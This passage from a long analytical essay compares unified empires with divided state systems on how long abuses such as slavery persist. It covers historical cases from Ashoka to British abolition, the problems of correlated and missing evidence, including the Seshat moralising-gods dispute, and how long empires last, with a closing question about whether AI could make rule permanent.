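Ashoka's own aims were also limited. He asked people to treat their servants properly (many translators render the word as "slaves"), but he did not free any slaves. No surviving edict lets the people deported from Kalinga go home, and the edict expressing his remorse is missing from the two sites in Kalinga.

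Ashoka hoped his descendants would keep his rules for as long as the sun and moon shone. Dhammika thinks we can't know how well the reforms worked or how long they lasted. Macmillan's *Governing an Indian Empire* notes that the empire broke apart shortly after Ashoka's death, so the reforms had little time to work. Around 185 BCE the general Pushyamitra killed the last Mauryan king and took power. According to a later inscription, he performed two horse sacrifices, so the ban on sacrifice lasted about seventy years at most in the empire's old heartland.

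### Wang Mang's ban on selling slaves

Wang Mang, a regent who took the Chinese throne from the Han dynasty in 9 CE, attacked slavery more directly. In an edict preserved in Ban Gu's *From the History of the Former Han Dynasty*, he condemned markets that penned people up "like cattle and horses" and owners who punished their slaves with death. He blamed the Qin dynasty, but The World of Chinese's *China's Long Road to Abolishing Slavery* dates the earliest references to buying and selling slaves to the Warring States period, before Qin unified China.

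Wang renamed all land "king's fields" and all slaves "private retainers", and he forbade anyone to buy or sell either. Families with more than their share of land had to give the surplus to relatives and neighbours. He threatened critics of the land system with exile beyond the frontiers. But he did not free the slaves, who stayed with the same masters.

Ban Gu records that the courts punished a great many people, from nobles to commoners, for selling land and slaves. In 12 CE, three years after banning the sales, Wang allowed them again when an official warned him that even the ancient sage kings could not have revived the old land system so suddenly. The modern introduction to Ban Gu's text attributes the failure of the reforms mainly to families with large estates. Ban Gu served the dynasty that replaced Wang and had reason to make him look foolish, but he would hardly have needed to invent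 so many prosecutions to do that.

Rebels killed Wang in 23 CE. The first emperor of the restored Han dynasty then freed several categories of slaves, including some whose families had sold them during the famine and war, and in 35 CE he ended the lighter punishment for killing a slave. His decree repeated Wang's phrase that human beings are the noblest creation of heaven and earth. Wang's enemies thus adopted a milder form of his policy, although slavery remained legal in China until 1910.

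### Outcasts in China and dogs in Japan

Qing law divided people into "good" commoners and "debased" groups, who could not sit the civil service examinations or marry commoners. The debased included slaves and some communities whose members inherited the status. In 1723 the Yongzheng emperor released the musicians' households of Shanxi and Shaanxi from debased status. According to tradition, an early Ming emperor had degraded their ancestors for supporting his rival. Over the next seven years Yongzheng also released the "fallen people" of Shaoxing, hereditary servants in Huizhou, beggar households near Suzhou, and the boat people of Guangdong, whom he allowed to live on land.

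No later emperor reversed the reform before the dynasty fell in 1912, but it was much less complete in practice. In 1771 the court ruled that a released family could enter the examinations only from the fourth generation after it gave up its degrading work. Masters in Huizhou disputed their servants' freedom in the courts for generations, and commoners in Shaoxing still refused to marry the fallen people in the early twentieth century. The historian Matthew Sommer also sees a harsher purpose in the reform. The law had tolerated sex work by women of the musicians' households because of their status, and once they became commoners it treated the same work as a crime.

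Yongzheng's order probably survived because it mostly removed a burden the state had imposed. An official could obey by changing a register. Wang Mang, by contrast, had needed thousands of rich families to give up property, and the shogun Tokugawa Tsunayoshi, who ruled Japan from 1680 to 1709, tried to change how everyone treated animals.

From the mid-1680s Tsunayoshi issued a long series of laws on compassion for living things. They are famous for protecting dogs, but they also covered horses, birds and fish, and forbade people to abandon infants or sick travellers. In the 1690s his officials built kennels outside Edo, now Tokyo, that held tens of thousands of stray dogs, and taxed the townspeople to feed the animals.

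Enforcement was severe but patchy. The historian Yamamuro Kyōko found records of 69 prosecutions over about 24 years, with 13 executions, far fewer than popular stories suggest. Asahi Monzaemon, a samurai in Nagoya, recorded 76 fishing trips in his diary while the laws were in force. On his deathbed Tsunayoshi reportedly asked his nephew and heir, Ienobu, to keep the laws for a hundred years. Ienobu dropped most of them within weeks but kept the rules against abandoning children and sick travellers.

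Samurai who resented the laws wrote many of the accounts of Tsunayoshi's reign. The historian Beatrice Bodart-Bailey argues that he was trying to restrain a warrior class used to casual violence, and he may have partly succeeded. Even so, the power that let him protect dogs throughout the country also let him execute people for killing them. The animals could not petition, revolt or move to another domain, so their protection depended on his opinion and ended when he died.

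### What it cost Britain to attack the slave trade

A hegemon can attack an abuse in places that it doesn't rule. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the leading example, and Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They count a policy as such an effort only if it is openly justified on moral grounds, it leaves the country's own citizens worse off on balance, and many of those citizens know that it does. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

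| Source of loss | Percent of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Indemnity to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trade and goods for slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |

These entries add up to 1.95, and the gap equals the entry for West African exports, which may overlap with the goods for slave traders. The £20 million indemnity was only partly a loss to Britain, since about half of it went to slave owners who lived there.

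The suppression effort accounts for less than 3 percent of the total. Most of the rest is income that Britons would have earned if they had kept buying and using slaves. Nobody can observe that income, but there is good evidence that it was large. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. The exact figure depends on how far the British colonies would have expanded if they had kept importing slaves. If only direct spending counts, the campaign cost less than a quarter of the 0.23 percent of national product that rich countries gave on average in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996.

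Britain's lost profits matter most to the dispute between rivalry and order. According to the argument from order, a state won't give up a profitable abuse alone because it would lose ground to its rivals. Britain did lose ground, with its share of world sugar production falling from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent in 1850, but it persisted with abolition.

Kaufmann and Pape explain this mainly by domestic politics. The core of the abolitionist movement was Dissenters, Protestants outside the established Church who saw slavery as one of several national sins that would bring God's punishment on England. They were never a majority, but after the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21 percent of voters. The two main parties were only 4 to 16 points apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so governments found it safer to give the Dissenters what they wanted. In 1850 Parliament rejected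 an attempt to withdraw the African patrols. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan, who found that ideology was the main factor behind votes to keep the patrols.

Britain's commitment to abolition had limits. In 1846 Parliament ended the tax advantage for sugar from British colonies, and demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil rose as British consumers bought slave-grown sugar from both countries.

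### Treaties and gunboats

The Royal Navy could not lawfully search a foreign ship in peacetime without its government's consent, so slave traders evaded the patrols by changing flags. Britain tried to obtain that consent from one government after another, by bribes, persuasion and threats. How hard it pushed depended on who was resisting:

- Parliament authorized the navy to search Portuguese ships without permission in 1839, and Portugal signed a satisfactory treaty in 1842.
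- In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there. Brazil began to enforce its own ban on imports that year.
- In 1845 French anger forced Britain to suspend an agreement that had let it search French ships.
- In 1841, and again off Cuba in 1858, Britain backed down when the United States objected. The United States agreed to mutual searches only in 1862, during its civil war.

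Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the slave trade. Abolition began in a few states among many and spread largely because one of them had the strongest navy. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the resulting treaties as one of the first international treaty regimes, which eventually extended across the Americas, the Arab world, and East and West Africa. The regime rested on the idea that states could enforce a humanitarian rule, by military force if necessary.

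That idea was open to abuse. British courts in Sierra Leone freed people from captured ships but bound many of them to years of apprenticeship or put them in the army. At a conference in Brussels in 1889–90, called partly to suppress the African slave trade, King Leopold II of Belgium won the right to levy import duties in the Congo, his personal colony. His agents there were forcing villagers to gather ivory and rubber. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes that liberals should use force sparingly and should not turn the campaign against the slave trade into a myth.

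### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Unless abolition was bound to come, the number of states may have affected whether it came at all, not only when. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that abolition was *contingent*, meaning that it could easily not have happened, relying largely on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006). Brown points out that many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without acting against it. He argues that this changed because the American Revolution made Britons anxious about their empire's moral standing, which gave opposition to slavery a political value. Without the revolution, abolitionists would also have faced the slave owners of Virginia and Jamaica together in one empire.

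The Dutch are good evidence for MacAskill. They were rich, commercial and largely Protestant, so on most theories that link abolition to economic development or religion, they should have had a strong movement early. Theirs was small, and they freed the slaves in Suriname only in 1863. In Britain, the House of Commons rejected an abolition bill in 1796 by 74 votes to 70. That vote shows that the date of abolition depended on luck, but not that abolition itself did, because supporters could reintroduce the bill and eventually did.

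Critics object to how MacAskill handles economics. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that slavery helped finance British industry, and that Britain turned against it when it no longer served British capitalism. Logos' *What We Owe the Past* complains that MacAskill dismisses Williams without engaging with him. It also complains that MacAskill cites the historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn considers his own findings consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. It notes that MacAskill's hero, the eighteenth-century Quaker Benjamin Lay, opposed slavery as part of a wider attack on market values, and that MacAskill mentions resistance by enslaved people only in passing.

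Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Blackburn's book is largely about how slavery grew and what it contributed to British industry, so his agreement with Williams may not extend to the reasons for abolition. Kaufmann and Pape regard the claim that British sugar colonies were already declining before abolition as discredited, and their production figures support them. The omission of enslaved people is more serious. Enslaved rebels in Saint-Domingue forced French officials to declare them free in 1793, and France abolished slavery in all its colonies the next year. Napoleon restored it in 1802, but he could not reconquer Saint-Domingue. Abolition there did not depend on British Dissenters, though enslaved people probably could not have succeeded in the same way where troops and free colonists greatly outnumbered them.

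Several governments also acted before Britain. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780. Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade from 1803, partly because its ministers expected Britain and France to abolish theirs soon and then press smaller nations to follow. American Quakers also sent antislavery books to England. Because of these connections, the cases are weaker evidence that abolition was likely than independent decisions would be.

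If abolition had a 5 percent chance of starting in any one state in a century (an invented figure), the chance of it starting somewhere would be about 64 percent with twenty independent states, compared with 5 percent for a single empire. But when Denmark left the Atlantic slave trade, almost nothing changed for the people whom other nations were shipping. If abolition can spread only from the strongest state, what matters is the chance that it starts there, which is still 5 percent. Rivalry can give reformers many places to start, but ending the Atlantic trade also took something closer to the power of a single authority.

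### Slavery in the American union

The United States shows both effects in one country. Under the Constitution of 1787, a slave who escaped to another state remained a slave, and the owner could reclaim him. Congress passed laws in 1793 and 1850 to enforce this. The 1850 law let federal commissioners decide cases without a jury and barred the accused from testifying. It paid a commissioner ten dollars for sending someone into slavery and five for setting someone free. Anyone who helped a fugitive risked a fine of 1,000 dollars and six months in prison. When federal officials returned Anthony Burns from Boston to Virginia in 1854, soldiers lined the streets to hold back the crowd.

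Massachusetts had ended slavery in the 1780s, but as a member of the union it could not give Burns refuge. Canada could, because Britain had abolished slavery there and its government did not return people merely for escaping. Tens of thousands of Americans fled to Canada before the Civil War, although it was much farther from most plantations than the free states were.

Some abolitionists concluded that the union should break up. William Lloyd Garrison, who edited the antislavery newspaper *The Liberator*, campaigned from the 1840s under the slogan "No union with slaveholders". He argued that northern soldiers and money protected slavery. If the North left, he said, it would stop returning fugitives, and the slave states would be too weak to hold their slaves. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, agreed at first but had changed his mind by the early 1850s. He thought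 breaking up the union would free the North from guilt but leave the slaves with their masters.

The numbers seem to support Douglass in this argument. The 1850 census counted about a thousand runaways that year, or roughly one slave in 3,000. A closer border would have increased the number, but probably not enough to end slavery. Slavery also had little chance of ending peacefully under the union's law. Kaufmann and Pape point out that abolition needed a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states had to accept. The fifteen slave states of 1860 could have blocked an amendment until the country had sixty states.

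Southern states seceded after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to stop slavery from spreading. The war that followed killed around 700,000 soldiers, more than 2 percent of the population, and freed about four million people. The Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 abolished slavery throughout the country, including in Kentucky and Delaware, two slave states that had stayed in the union and whose legislatures had voted against the amendment. A separate northern country could not have done this. Lincoln had gone to war to preserve the union, and without that aim the North might have let the South go. Slavery in an independent South could then have lasted for decades, as it did in Cuba until 1886 and Brazil until 1888.

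Later governments kept the amendment but did much less to enforce the freedom it promised. The amendment allowed forced labour as a punishment for crime, and southern states arrested large numbers of Black men and leased them to mines and plantations. Federal troops stopped protecting Black citizens' rights in the South in 1877, and for most of the next eighty years Congress did little to restrain the states. The local power that had helped Massachusetts shelter people fleeing slavery before the war let Mississippi abuse its Black residents after it.

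### The United States without a rival

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no military equal, a situation scholars of international relations call *unipolarity*. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that this made the world more peaceful, because no state could hope to win a contest with the leading power. In *Unrest Assured* (winter 2011–12), Monteiro replied that unipolarity removed one kind of war but encouraged others. During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could often find protection from the other. Under unipolarity it has no such protector. If it distrusts the United States, it may seek weapons or test how far it can go, and the United States may attack it.

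Monteiro counted wars between states since 1816:

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–89 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, added up over all great powers | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of those years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |

The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those 22 years were less than a tenth of its history but included more than a quarter of its years at war.

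The 59 percent figure is a fair measure of how often the leading power fought, but a poor one of how warlike the whole system was. With seven great powers, one can fight while six are at peace, which lowers the average. Counting wars per calendar year gives a different order. Wars involving a great power broke out about once every four years when there were several great powers, once every fifteen years during the Cold War, and once every five and a half years after it.

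Wohlforth (2012) called the unipolar period the most peaceful ever, by the number of wars, the number of people killed, and the chance that any one person would die in organized violence. He described Monteiro's measure as a "very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'", and added that well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents, which Monteiro's theory of war between states doesn't explain. Duck of Minerva's *Get Real! Chicago IR guys out in force* (2012) also contrasted Monteiro's figures with Pinker's and Joshua Goldstein's evidence that violence was declining. Since then, wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine have killed hundreds of thousands of people, so the record looks worse than it did in 2012. These wars are hard to use as evidence for either side, because scholars disagree about whether American dominance had already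 ended.

The world can be peaceful while its leading state is belligerent, and later research points that way. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) finds that the United States intervened significantly more often after 1990, even after controlling for earlier interventions and other likely causes. It does not conclude that the whole system had more conflict. Its data set contains 392 interventions from 1776 to 2019, more than a quarter of them after the Cold War (Responsible Statecraft, 2022). Many of these were not wars, because the data set includes threats and displays of force.

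Whether unipolarity caused the interventions is a separate question. The American Prospect's *How does unipolarity effect the likelihood of war?* uses bargaining theory to argue that it should not. If everyone knows that one state has become stronger, weaker states should concede more without a fight. But the theory assumes that both sides agree about how strong each is and what each intends, and Monteiro's mechanism depends on weak states being unsure of American intentions.

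The United States has kept fighting wars as its rivals have grown. Persuasion's *America's Long War in the Middle East* counts a third Gulf war in 2026, after those of 1991 and 2003. *The Unipolar Delusion* (Gvalia and Lebanidze, 2026) argues that American officials may accept that great-power competition has returned but still act as if American dominance were unchallenged.

### Critics a hegemon cannot silence

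Monteiro says his theory doesn't apply to empires or to a state strong enough to control how all others behave abroad. This limit on the theory is also a good reason not to treat Britain or the United States as models of a universal ruler. Both could spread a reform or commit an abuse far from home, but they also faced governments, courts and newspapers they did not control.

Cold War rivalry with the Soviet Union helped change how the United States treated its own citizens. In December 1952 the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to rule against racially segregated schools, arguing that discrimination provided "grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and quoting the secretary of state on the damage to foreign relations. The Court did so in 1954. The historian Mary Dudziak shows in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that such worries made presidents more willing to support reform, but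 also made officials content with changes that looked good overseas. Black Americans who brought the lawsuits and organized the protests did most of the work of winning reform.

Foreign criticism had less effect on the United States once the Soviet Union was gone. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA abducted suspects and tortured some of them in secret prisons. President Obama closed the programme in January 2009, after criticism at home and abroad. Later that year an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for seizing an Egyptian cleric on a street in Milan. The United States refused to hand them over, and none of them went to prison in Italy. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Macedonia and Poland for helping the CIA.

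Those judgments recorded the abuses but fell far short of forcing a superpower to punish its own agents. A universal ruler would face even less outside pressure, because he would control every court that might hear such a case.

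## How much a few historical cases can prove

Both sides of the argument can list many rulers, from Korea to Peru, who kept or ended cruel practices. These lists prove less than their length suggests, because many of the cases share a history and historians know some of them far better than others.

### Dynasties that copied one another

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor told a meeting in London that certain marriage customs tended to go together among the more than three hundred peoples he had compared. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of those peoples were independent cases. If ten neighbours had borrowed a custom from the same source, Tylor would have counted one event ten times.

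China's unified dynasties are far from independent cases. Qin, Han, Sui, Tang, Yuan, Ming and Qing can't be counted as seven separate trials of what one ruler does with a region, because the Han kept much of Qin's administration and later dynasties worked from the law books of earlier ones. Bodde and Morris estimated in *Law in Imperial China* (1967) that 30 to 40 percent of the Qing code's statutes went back more or less unchanged to the Tang code of 653. A harsh rule about disobedient sons that officials copied from an earlier code is not new evidence of what an emperor without rivals would do. Korea and Japan also add less evidence than they seem to, because Korea's Chosŏn kings adopted the Ming code as their criminal law and Japan's court modelled its code of 701 on the Tang code.

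Europe's states were not independent cases either. Judges in dozens of them tortured suspects partly because they had trained in the same Roman and church law. Rivalry itself is also supposed to work partly through copying, since Turchin thinks rulers may imitate successful rivals more often than they eliminate failing ones. The more rulers copied each other, the fewer independent cases Europe supplies. For a claim about whole systems of states, the 85 or so sovereign states that Dincecco and Wang counted are closer to one case than to 85.

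Statisticians use an effective number of cases to describe how much information is lost when cases are correlated. If *n* cases all have the same correlation *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.26, ten cases are equivalent to about three independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to fewer than four, so adding more dynasties barely helps.

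### What else set Europe and China apart

Economists usually define the effect of a cause as the difference between what happened in a place and what would have happened there without the cause. Nobody can observe both, so they compare the average outcome in many places that had the cause with the average in many similar places that didn't. Koyama points out that this method can't be used for the largest historical questions because they have no control group. For example, there is no second Europe that was ruled by an emperor after Rome fell to compare with the real one.

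With only two regions to compare, any lasting difference between them could explain the outcome equally well. Turchin observes that Europe has an infinite number of unique features, and that an explanation based entirely on one of them might be true but can't be tested. One of his examples is the marriage pattern of north-western Europe, where women typically married late and many worked as servants first. This pattern could have affected how parents treated daughters, whether Europe was unified or divided.

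Europe's marriage law may have contributed to some of the wars that scholars attribute to its political division. Koyama notes that polygamy gave later Chinese emperors plenty of sons, while European kings who had no legitimate son left a succession crisis. The War of the Spanish Succession, for example, followed the death of a childless king.

### Cases that people remember

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues argue in *Big Gods and big science* (2022) that cherry-picking is inevitable when people test theories of history by example. Including examples on both sides doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how much weight each side deserves.

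If historians hear mostly of long-lasting abuses, their comparison can be biased even when every fact is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that empires end half of their abuses after 20 years and the other half after 600, while divided regions end every abuse after 300. The average is 310 years in the empires and 300 in the divided regions. But a historian who hears only of abuses that lasted at least a century will compare 600 years with 300 and conclude that unity makes abuses last twice as long.

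The same bias applies to reformers. Historians remember Ashoka partly because few conquerors publicly regretted a conquest, so he is a poor guide to how other emperors behaved.

### Suffering that nobody wrote down

Historians can try to estimate the death toll of An Lushan's rebellion only because the Tang kept population registers. Most wars between small medieval lords left no such records, so many of their victims are missing from the totals, which makes the Tang empire look worse by comparison.

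Written records can also flatter a ruler. Ashoka's inscriptions express concern for prisoners and animals, which is evidence of good intentions, but no prisoner left an account of his jails. What a record reveals depends on why somebody kept it, so a count of taxpayers may be better evidence of a catastrophe than a ruler's edicts.

Slavery shows how uneven the evidence is. Historians can count the victims of the Atlantic trade fairly well because merchants, insurers and customs officers recorded the voyages. The slave trade across the Sahara lasted more than a thousand years but left no comparable records, so historians have to estimate its total, probably several million, from scattered reports. Even the Atlantic records count people loaded and landed, and contain very little about what happened to them on the plantations.

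Violence against women inside the household rarely reached a court unless someone died. Animals appear in records mainly as property. Officials compiling Domesday Book in 1086 counted the pigs and sheep in some English counties but had no reason to note how people treated them.

A law that protects victims can make a society look crueller. If owners killed 1,000 slaves in each of two regions, and courts investigated half of the killings in one region and a twentieth in the other, the archives would contain 500 cases from the first and 50 from the second. A historian who trusted the archives would conclude that owners killed ten times as many slaves in the region with the better courts.

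### What a blank means: the dispute over moralising gods

A large database that codes every society by the same rules should reduce cherry-picking. One of the best known is Seshat: Global History Databank, which records features of past societies century by century. Whitehouse, François and colleagues used it in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (2019) to test the "Big Gods" hypothesis, which is that belief in gods who punish people for wronging each other helped strangers cooperate, and so helped large societies grow.

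The study, published in *Nature*, covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. It combined 51 measures, such as population and levels of government, into a social complexity score from 0 to 1. It also used four measures of whether people believed in supernatural punishment for immoral behaviour. In the 12 regions with data from before and after such beliefs first appeared, complexity grew more than five times faster before than after. The beliefs usually appeared soon after a society passed a score of 0.6, which corresponds to about a million people. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that large societies came before these beliefs. They acknowledged that the societies were not statistically independent, and adjusted for distance, date and language.

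Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, checked the code behind the study. Of the 801 observations about moralising gods, 490 (61 percent) were labelled "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The code changed all of these to "absent", and the study did not mention the change. Only one of the 12 regions had a known absence in the data before moralising gods first appeared there.

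Most of the unknowns came from small societies without writing, so the recoding made the gods appear to arrive later. In Hawaii they seemed to arrive with the Europeans who wrote the beliefs down, although ethnographic evidence suggests that Hawaiians already believed in them. The study had also assigned conquerors' traits to the regions they conquered. In its data, the populations of the Deccan in India and two other regions therefore jumped from a few thousand to between 18 and 22 million within a century. The jump came just before the conquerors' well-documented religion appeared, so it counted as growth before the gods arrived.

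Moving each first appearance of the beliefs back by one century reversed the result. Beheim and colleagues then excluded six regions where the beliefs had arrived by conquest or mission. In the other six, growth rates did not differ significantly before and after the beliefs appeared, and reversing the original finding took a shift of 300 years. Their model suggested that the beliefs had probably emerged about 960 years before anyone recorded them.

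Whitehouse and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection about writing. They noted that in 9 of the 12 regions, writing came before the gods, by an average of 400 years. But the earliest writing in places such as Mesopotamia was mostly accounting records, which would not mention divine justice even if everyone believed in it.

Leaving out the unknowns, as Beheim and colleagues did in one of their tests, also biases the result. The near-perfect correlation they report between "unknown" and "absent" implies that only about a dozen of the 311 remaining observations were known absences. Moralising gods are therefore present in almost all of those 311, because scribes seldom recorded that a belief was absent.

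Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the paper in 2021, saying they had mistakenly written "unknown" where experts had good grounds for inferring an absence. They rechecked the data and published 210 pages of explanation, with tables justifying each code. The new data show some belief in supernatural punishment in Hawaii from about the year 1000, eight centuries before Europeans recorded it. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022) reported that the main findings had not significantly changed after the revision. Turchin and colleagues now attribute the growth of both large societies and moralising religion mainly to warfare and productive farming.

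Benjamin Purzycki, one of the original critics, and his colleagues objected that the team had replaced most of the blanks with inferred absences. The full title of their paper, *Coding, causality, and statistical craft* (2023), calls the question "unresolved". Turchin and colleagues reply that every inference has a written reason, and that they still enter "unknown" where the evidence is insufficient. Written reasons are clearly better than an undisclosed change in the code, because readers can check them. But some of the inferences go back a long way. For the area around Paris, the team uses the known religions of pre-Christian Europe to infer what people believed in the third millennium BCE, when nobody there could write. The team also knew, when it made these inferences, which answers would restore its original finding.

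Both sides had a stake in the outcome. The critics included Ara Norenzayan, a leading proponent of the Big Gods hypothesis, and several people who work on a rival database. Whitehouse has long promoted a theory that gives ritual more importance than belief. Agreement among later studies can't easily settle the matter, because so many of them use the same data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a survey of mathematical work on history, found eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat.

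A database of cruelty would have even more missing entries than a database of gods. Empires usually left more written records than small kingdoms, so counting a lack of recorded cruelty as evidence that none occurred would make small kingdoms look less cruel than they were. Assuming instead that every society without such records was cruel would hide any real difference between unified empires and divided state systems.

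### Working out the odds

Copying and coding errors greatly affect how confident anyone should be. Suppose we start at even odds on the claim that abuses last longer under one ruler than under many. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that we would have a 60 percent chance of seeing the evidence in a typical case if the claim were true and a 40 percent chance if it were false. Each case then multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5.

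If ten independent cases each multiply the odds by 1.5, the result is about 58 to 1. If the cases copied one another so much that they count as only three independent ones, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1.

Now suppose that historians misread one case in four, mistaking a case against the claim for one that supports it, or the reverse. The 60 percent becomes 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 percent, and the 40 percent becomes 45. Each case now multiplies the odds by only 55/45, or about 1.22, so two such cases together provide about as much evidence as one reliable case.

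| Evidence | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent cases | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| Ten independent cases, half weight | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| Worth three independent cases | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| Worth three independent cases, half weight | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |

The last row is still some evidence for the claim, but someone who began at 4 to 1 against it would end at about 2 to 1 against. The calculation also favors the claim by assuming that every case supports it, when caste in divided India and the long survival of serfdom east of the Elbe count against it. If one of the three independent cases counted against the claim, the odds would be 1.5 to 1 before the allowance for coding and 1.2 to 1 after it.

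### Comparisons that hold more constant

Researchers can do better by comparing places that have more in common than Europe and China do, most simply by staying inside one region. Turchin quotes the sociologist Jean Baechler's claim that capitalism flourished each time China was politically divided, but this doesn't show how slaves or women fared. Finley and Koyama studied German towns during the Black Death and found more violence where rulers competed.

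Before-and-after comparisons follow one place through a change of system. After Japan was unified, its wars nearly stopped, but its outcasts' status hardened. The method's weakness is that other things change at the same time. Japan's new rulers also restricted foreign trade and travel, so unification itself may not have hardened the outcasts' status.

Border studies compare places just inside a boundary with places just outside it, on the assumption that climate, soil and custom change little over a few miles. The economist Melissa Dell used one in 2010 to study the *mita*, under which Spain made highland communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in its mines from 1573 to 1812. Household consumption was still about 25 percent lower in former *mita* districts than in those just outside the boundary, and more children had stunted growth. The harm from a cruel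 institution can evidently last nearly two centuries after it ends.

Other border studies favour empires. In 2016 Sascha Becker and colleagues compared communities on either side of the old Habsburg frontier in eastern Europe and found that people on the Habsburg side trusted courts and police more and paid fewer bribes. Fabian Wahl found in 2017 that the part of Germany that Rome once ruled is still more brightly lit at night than the part beyond the frontier, an indirect sign of greater wealth. He attributes this largely to Roman roads.

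These border studies cannot settle whether one ruler is crueller than many. Both sides of Dell's boundary belonged to the Spanish empire, and the land across the Habsburg frontier mostly belonged to other empires. Wahl compares an empire with its neighbours, but he measures wealth, not cruelty. People, goods and ideas also cross borders, which weakens the comparison. If a harsh ruler treats his subjects better because they could leave, the two sides will look alike even though the border has made him less harsh.

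Every place in these studies also had other states beyond its borders. The emperor's German towns had foreign kings nearby, and Tokugawa Japan traded with the Dutch and the Chinese. On Scheidel's population figures, Rome ruled between a fifth and just over two fifths of humanity. Extending a trend from small kingdoms through Rome to the whole world means assuming that losing the last neighbour matters no more than losing the earlier ones. That is doubtful, because a fugitive needs only one country that will take him in, so going from two countries to one could matter more to him than going from fifty to two.

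## What ended past empires, and whether AI would remove it

Every empire that did not turn into a nation state broke up, so no people has yet had to live under the same rulers forever. Some philosophers think AI could end that pattern. Whether they are right depends on what brought down past empires and how many of those causes AI could remove.

### How long empires lasted

Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the list, in which eighteen of the empires lasted a century or less, while Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted about a thousand years.

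These lifetimes fit an exponential curve, which means that an empire's risk of ending in any given year did not depend on its age. On Arbesman's estimate, the chance that an empire survived for *t* centuries was e^(−0.46*t*), or 63 percent for one century, 25 percent for three and 1 percent for ten.

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found a different pattern in a larger set of 324 states from before 1800. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that states become less resilient as they age, perhaps because inequality grows or farmers wear out the land. Scheffer said in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that the form of government made very little difference.

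The rise in risk may be an illusion. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state that fell after a few years may have left no trace, or historians may have recorded it as an uprising. He kept Arbesman's constant risk and multiplied it by the chance that a state of a given age was recorded. If that chance were 1 − e^(−0.01*t*), with *t* now in years (the 0.01 is invented), historians would know of 18 percent of the states that lasted 20 years and 98 percent of those that lasted 400. Young states would then look safer than they were. Wand's model fits one of Scheffer's two databases about as well as the ageing model does, and the other slightly less well, so nobody can yet say whether empires really became more likely to fall as they aged.

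The definition of a state's end matters for the study of cruelty. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), which describes the larger database, counts a state as ended when one Chinese dynasty replaced another, or when Rome turned from a republic into an empire. The Qing kept most of the Ming law code, including its rules on torture, so an abuse could outlive several of the states that practised it.

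Under the constant-risk model, an empire's risk of ending is about 0.46 percent a year, by Arbesman's figure. If AI removed nine-tenths of that risk, the average empire would last about 2,200 years, and one in a hundred would reach 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to fall about 6,600-fold. Predicting endless rule therefore means claiming that AI would remove nearly every cause of failure, including causes nobody has thought of. But a cruel government that lasted even 2,200 years would outlast caste's history so far.

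### An empire that kept coming back

The Chinese empire lasted, with interruptions, for 2,132 years. In *The Everlasting Empire* (2012), the historian Yuri Pines argues that it kept re-forming because people believed it should. During the Warring States period, before the empire existed, thinkers who disagreed about almost everything else agreed that peace required a single ruler, and no major school defended permanent division. The Confucian philosopher Mencius told a king that unity would settle the world, and that a man who took no pleasure in killing could unite it.

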